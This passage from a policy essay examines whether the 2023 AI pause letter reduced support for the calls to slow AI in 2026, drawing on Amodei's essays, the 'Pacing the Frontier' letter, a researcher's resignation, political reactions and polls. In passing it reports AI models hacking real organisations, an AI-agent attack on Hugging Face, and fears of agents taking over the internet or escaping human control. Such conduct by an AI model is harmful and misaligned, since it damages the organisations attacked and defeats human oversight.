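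The stronger measures would do harm if Clark was wrong. Laboratories that adopted extreme security would become miserable places to work, and might later abandon it. Mandatory testing before release would slow development, and he saw the fight over SB 1047 as a preview of the backlash. Advocates could stage alarming demonstrations of misuse to get policymakers' attention, but if the misuse never came, they would look alarmist and make people less sensitive to later risks. Clark did not claim to know the answer, and proposed only that people like him be more open about how hard the problem was.

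Suppose the chance that powerful AI arrives soon is one in five. Acting strongly is then worthwhile if being unprepared would be more than four times as bad as having acted for nothing, and a catastrophe would very easily meet that condition. The choice becomes difficult only if acting for nothing also makes people less willing to act later, when a catastrophe might really be coming. The result of the two-period calculation for the pause letter depends on the same uncertain effect.

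### Were binding rules premature in 2023?

In June 2026 Amodei backed mandatory testing, which his co-founder Clark had listed 15 months earlier among the measures they might regret. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

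He did not think he should have asked for this sooner. He argued that it was still unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy. He wrote that when a company draws up a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its list much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. He therefore favoured laws that first made developers disclose their safety practices, followed by stricter laws once there was evidence to justify them.

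The history of the replication threshold supports Amodei, because a law that fixed it in 2023 might have forced companies to take precautions that Anthropic, at least, later considered unnecessary. But his proposal names four kinds of danger and leaves much of the detail to the testers. Congress could have passed such a law in 2023, before anyone knew the right tests, although the few outside testers at the time would have struggled to carry it out. Amodei also values voluntary policies for being easy to revise, but this allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

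Amodei's timetable is harder to defend. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that if AI keeps improving at its current rate for only another year or two, it will probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The European Union took about three years to get its AI Act from proposal to the Parliament's approval. At that speed, an American law proposed in June 2026 would pass in mid-2029, at least a year after the point he was worried about. A law proposed when the pause letter appeared would have passed in spring 2026, about when Anthropic decided that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release.

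Congress might well have refused to act in 2023, and it may move faster now that the danger is easier to see. Amodei noticed that policymakers had become unusually open to action, but he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Manheim had predicted something close to this for people who waited.

Clearer signs of danger have not ended the disagreement about pausing either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November for slowing down and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and developers could make it safe. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part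 2"*. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible so that China would take the offer of a deal seriously.

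## Did later calls for restraint find less support?

If the pause letter damaged campaigners' credibility, later warnings should have met more disbelief, and some officials should have turned campaigners away because of the letter. Two large public appeals test this. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build ways of slowing AI down. By then developers were reporting serious dangers from their own models, so the 2026 letter is the better test of whether support was missing when it was needed.

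### Three appeals

The institute did not scale back its demands after its 2023 call failed. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that its 2025 statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this time, as did Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the populist strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's own poll found that 64 percent agreed and 5 percent favoured the status quo. But the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no prohibition followed.

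The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside those companies. Around the time it appeared, the pause letter had one signatory from OpenAI, seven from DeepMind and none from Anthropic. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) copied the 2026 letter's list on its first day, when it had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

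Most employees still did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Almost a quarter of the people on the first day's list withheld their names.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
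|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Develop tools for slowing automated AI research |
| When development would slow | At once | At once, for work on superintelligence | Only if someone later decides to use the tools |
| Signatories | Academics and technology executives, but few staff of leading laboratories | Academics and public figures from left and right | Staff of leading laboratories, some very senior |
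| Official response | Support for its "core message" from European legislators, but no moratorium | No prohibition | Support from some American politicians, and talks between OpenAI and the White House |

### Why the 2026 letter asked for tools

The letter said that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the letter asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

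People could sign the 2026 letter even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but that any attempt should be planned properly beforehand, not improvised in a crisis. David Clyde of OpenAI, however, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Someone with Sawyer's doubts could sign the 2026 letter sincerely, whereas Moshe Vardi had supported the 2023 pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line of it.

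Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, compared the tools to critical infrastructure, which people have to research, test and build before they need it. In 2023, David Manheim had argued much the same about negotiations.

Mowshowitz thought "pace" was a very strong choice of word, and that far fewer people would have signed a letter that said "stop". Others thought the organisers had conceded too much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but "a far cry from real candor". He suspected that most readers would take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean models breaking into other companies' systems, while many signatories meant the end of human control. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but said the ambiguity was deliberate and defended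 it.

People who underestimate a danger won't feel cheated if nothing happens, but they may do too little about it. The pause letter had the opposite problem, because some readers thought it predicted disaster more definitely than it did. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* is by a writer who had once recommended building a "pause button" but later decided that the idea appealed to people mainly because it was so hard to object to.

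The careful wording may be a cost of the 2023 letter. If that letter had given "pause" a bad name, the organisers had to ask for less to get the same support, and a signature count would not show this. But less than two months earlier, on 4 June, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. People who work at AI companies also had their own reason to prefer a letter that did not ask them to stop work.

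### What signatories said about earlier letters

Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the 2026 letter "the first of this sort of letter that I find meaningfully reasonable". McCoy opposed stopping AI development, but liked that the letter asked the government for something the companies could not do on their own. The earlier letters had not put McCoy off the idea of signing one.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but said that pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023. He thought developers would have had little use for the extra time because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, or deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought even an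 extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

This is again the case for a surgical pause. Safety researchers told Scott Alexander in 2023 that they had unfinished work on GPT-4, which counts against that case. Amodei's objection is also about what a pause would have achieved. If he is right, the institute asked for something of little use, but that would not show that asking made people less willing to listen in 2026.

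In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Eight months later, he thought that evidence existed.

### The response in Washington

The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI as models became more capable. The following week Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the letter. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he cited recent cases of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacking real organisations, and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

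The administration had just finished a framework for overseeing the most advanced models, but Fortune (2026) reported that it would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators pressed for details and complained of an "unpredictable approach".

In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than Gottheimer. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to pace development together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They were now asking for something closer to the pause letter's demand than their own laws required.

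An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) said that none of the earlier calls to put the brakes on AI had made "the slightest difference". The writer did not dismiss the new letter for that reason, and hoped that people would listen to engineers who worked on the models. Failed appeals can discourage people from trying again, but that is a different problem from false alarms.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

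On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI for three years. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he accused them of unsafe practices and of underestimating what AI could do.

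Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, though more senior people had said much the same before to smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, warning that "the world is in peril" as he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in two days.

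Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate now supported the same bill.

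Others were sceptical. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, suggested that the full story was more complicated.

Coxon's warning attracted far more attention than Hinton's or Leike's, the opposite of what we would expect if people had simply been getting tired of alarms. Lichtenberg draws on work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can form around a true warning as easily as a false one, and something as trivial as who shares a post first can start it. The number of views therefore shows that a warning could still spread in 2026, but not that readers found Coxon more believable than Hinton.

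Amodei published his call for a slowdown the following weekend. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, followed by governments around the world. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman responded favourably, and so did Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, though other forces were still pushing them to go faster. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

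### Who brought up the old alarms?

The clearest example of someone using the 2023 call against a later warning came in June 2026, when Milton Mueller responded to Anthropic's remarks about an option to pause. Writing for the Internet Governance Project, a research group he helped to found, Mueller recalled that the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause "before runaway AI destroyed humanity" and noted that three years later "humans are still around". He added that most "doomers" had retreated to predicting the end of all jobs, although unemployment was only 4.3 percent.

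Mueller treated the letter as a forecast that had failed, a reaction very close to what Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted. But Mueller's main argument against a pause did not depend on what happened in 2023. He thought that every major government and company would have to take part, that each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could force a large country to comply. He had been making this argument for well over a year before Anthropic's statement. He also feared that talk of dangerous AI would give national security agencies more control over the technology. Given these views, he would probably have opposed Anthropic's idea even without the pause letter.

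In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the software developer Manton Reece was not sure he could take Anthropic seriously, because the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now "seems quaint, not dangerous". Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI when it held GPT-2 back. Reece also found it convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to suggest that its competitors stop. But he added, "Maybe they're right this time."

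In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) shared the suspicion about money but did not mention false alarms. He agreed with Amodei that an unregulated race between companies would produce the worst outcomes, but objected to letting Anthropic help decide how to regulate the race while the company was winning and preparing to go public. People like Karpf would discount a warning from Anthropic but still vote for a law.

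People did treat earlier alarms as a reason to doubt the warnings of 2026, as critics of the pause letter had expected. But neither Mueller nor Reece decided what governments or companies would do, and both had other reasons for their views.

### Trump, the accord and the midterms

President Trump, who could decide the matter, called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, just after Amodei's essay, according to the Associated Press. In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) thought Trump was heading for a fight with both industry leaders and Congress by dismissing the concerns.

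Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

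The accord may be voluntary partly because of disbelief, but the pause letter is an unlikely source of that disbelief. Trump had objected to Biden's AI policy over innovation and bias, and in 2026 even more money was at stake. Axios estimated that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI. A president could oppose strict rules for that reason alone, even if he trusted the people asking for them.

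Companies went somewhat further than the government required. When Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay in November, he also proposed principles for a law. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these included mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators inside each company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

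Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, did not think AI had decided many races, but noted that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favoured safety rules did well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. The results suggest that the public had not lost patience with warnings about AI, but voters could support candidates who raised these concerns without believing that AI would cause a catastrophe.

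### Did public opinion change?

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI throughout this period, though the Pew Research Center comes closest. In August 2023, 52 percent of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 50 percent said so in June 2025. Concern barely changed over those two quiet years, whereas it might have fallen if the public had come to see the warnings of 2023 as a false alarm. However, the question covers every kind of worry, from cheating at school to extinction, and both polls predate the events of 2026.

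The polls on stopping AI are even harder to compare. Around 60 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause in April 2023, and 64 percent agreed with the institute's position on superintelligence in 2025. The first question was about a short halt to some development and the second about a technology that did not yet exist, so the four-point difference is not evidence that support changed.

Lichtenberg reports that three polling organisations found that public opinion on data centres shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, more than 70 percent opposed a data centre in their own area, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices.

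### Other reasons for the support in 2026

More capable models are the most likely reason so many AI researchers signed in July. Their letter is about automated research, and several of them described seeing it happen. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stages of training at Anthropic, wrote that models did more of his team's work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, no longer wrote code himself. Nobody could have had this experience in March 2023, so the rise in signatures from one letter to the other is weak evidence of how the pause letter affected researchers' trust.

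Security incidents also contributed. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes the attack on Hugging Face as the event that ended researchers' optimism, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, along with AI's much faster improvement since the summer. But OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, a week before the letter came out, and Anthropic had asked for an option to pause in June. The attack probably brought in signatures and made politicians more receptive, but it can't have started the movement inside the companies.

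Fear of job losses gave some politicians a separate reason to act. Two weeks before the letter, more than 200 economists and AI experts called for measures against economic disruption, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026). Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting large gains from AI, thought it would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade.

Anger over data centres probably mattered more to voters and local politicians than to researchers, whose employers need them. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres that summer. Support for a halt was also becoming mainstream among House Democrats in July, although Anton Leicht had expected politicians to compete in denouncing the idea. Hinton had no such public anger to draw on when he gave his warning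 on leaving Google in 2023.

These causes overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed, but all of them appeared or grew well after 2023. If they explain most of the support, officials and researchers were responding mainly to what they could see in 2026, and any loss of trust from the pause letter was too small to stop them from supporting restraint.

### Could support have come sooner?

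The pause letter could still have reduced later support by enough to matter. Measuring its effect would require comparing support in 2026 with what support would have been without the letter, which nobody can observe.

If the letter had delayed the companies' employees and the White House in reaching their positions by three months, the record would still show little official interest in 2025 and a great deal by the autumn of 2026. An observer would see growing support and no sign of damage. Yet Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. A three-month delay would be a quarter to a half of that time.

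The letter could also have sped up the response to the incidents of 2026. Without it, fewer officials might have thought about catastrophic risk beforehand, and the response might have come three months later. The strong support that year is compatible with the letter having either delayed the response or sped it up.

A survey experiment could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could remind half of a group of congressional staff about the pause letter, then ask all of them whether they support the proposals of 2026. If the reminded half were less supportive, the letter would still be reducing support among people who remembered it. The experiment would miss officials who had stopped listening years earlier and campaigners who were deterred by the events of 2023 from ever asking for a pause.
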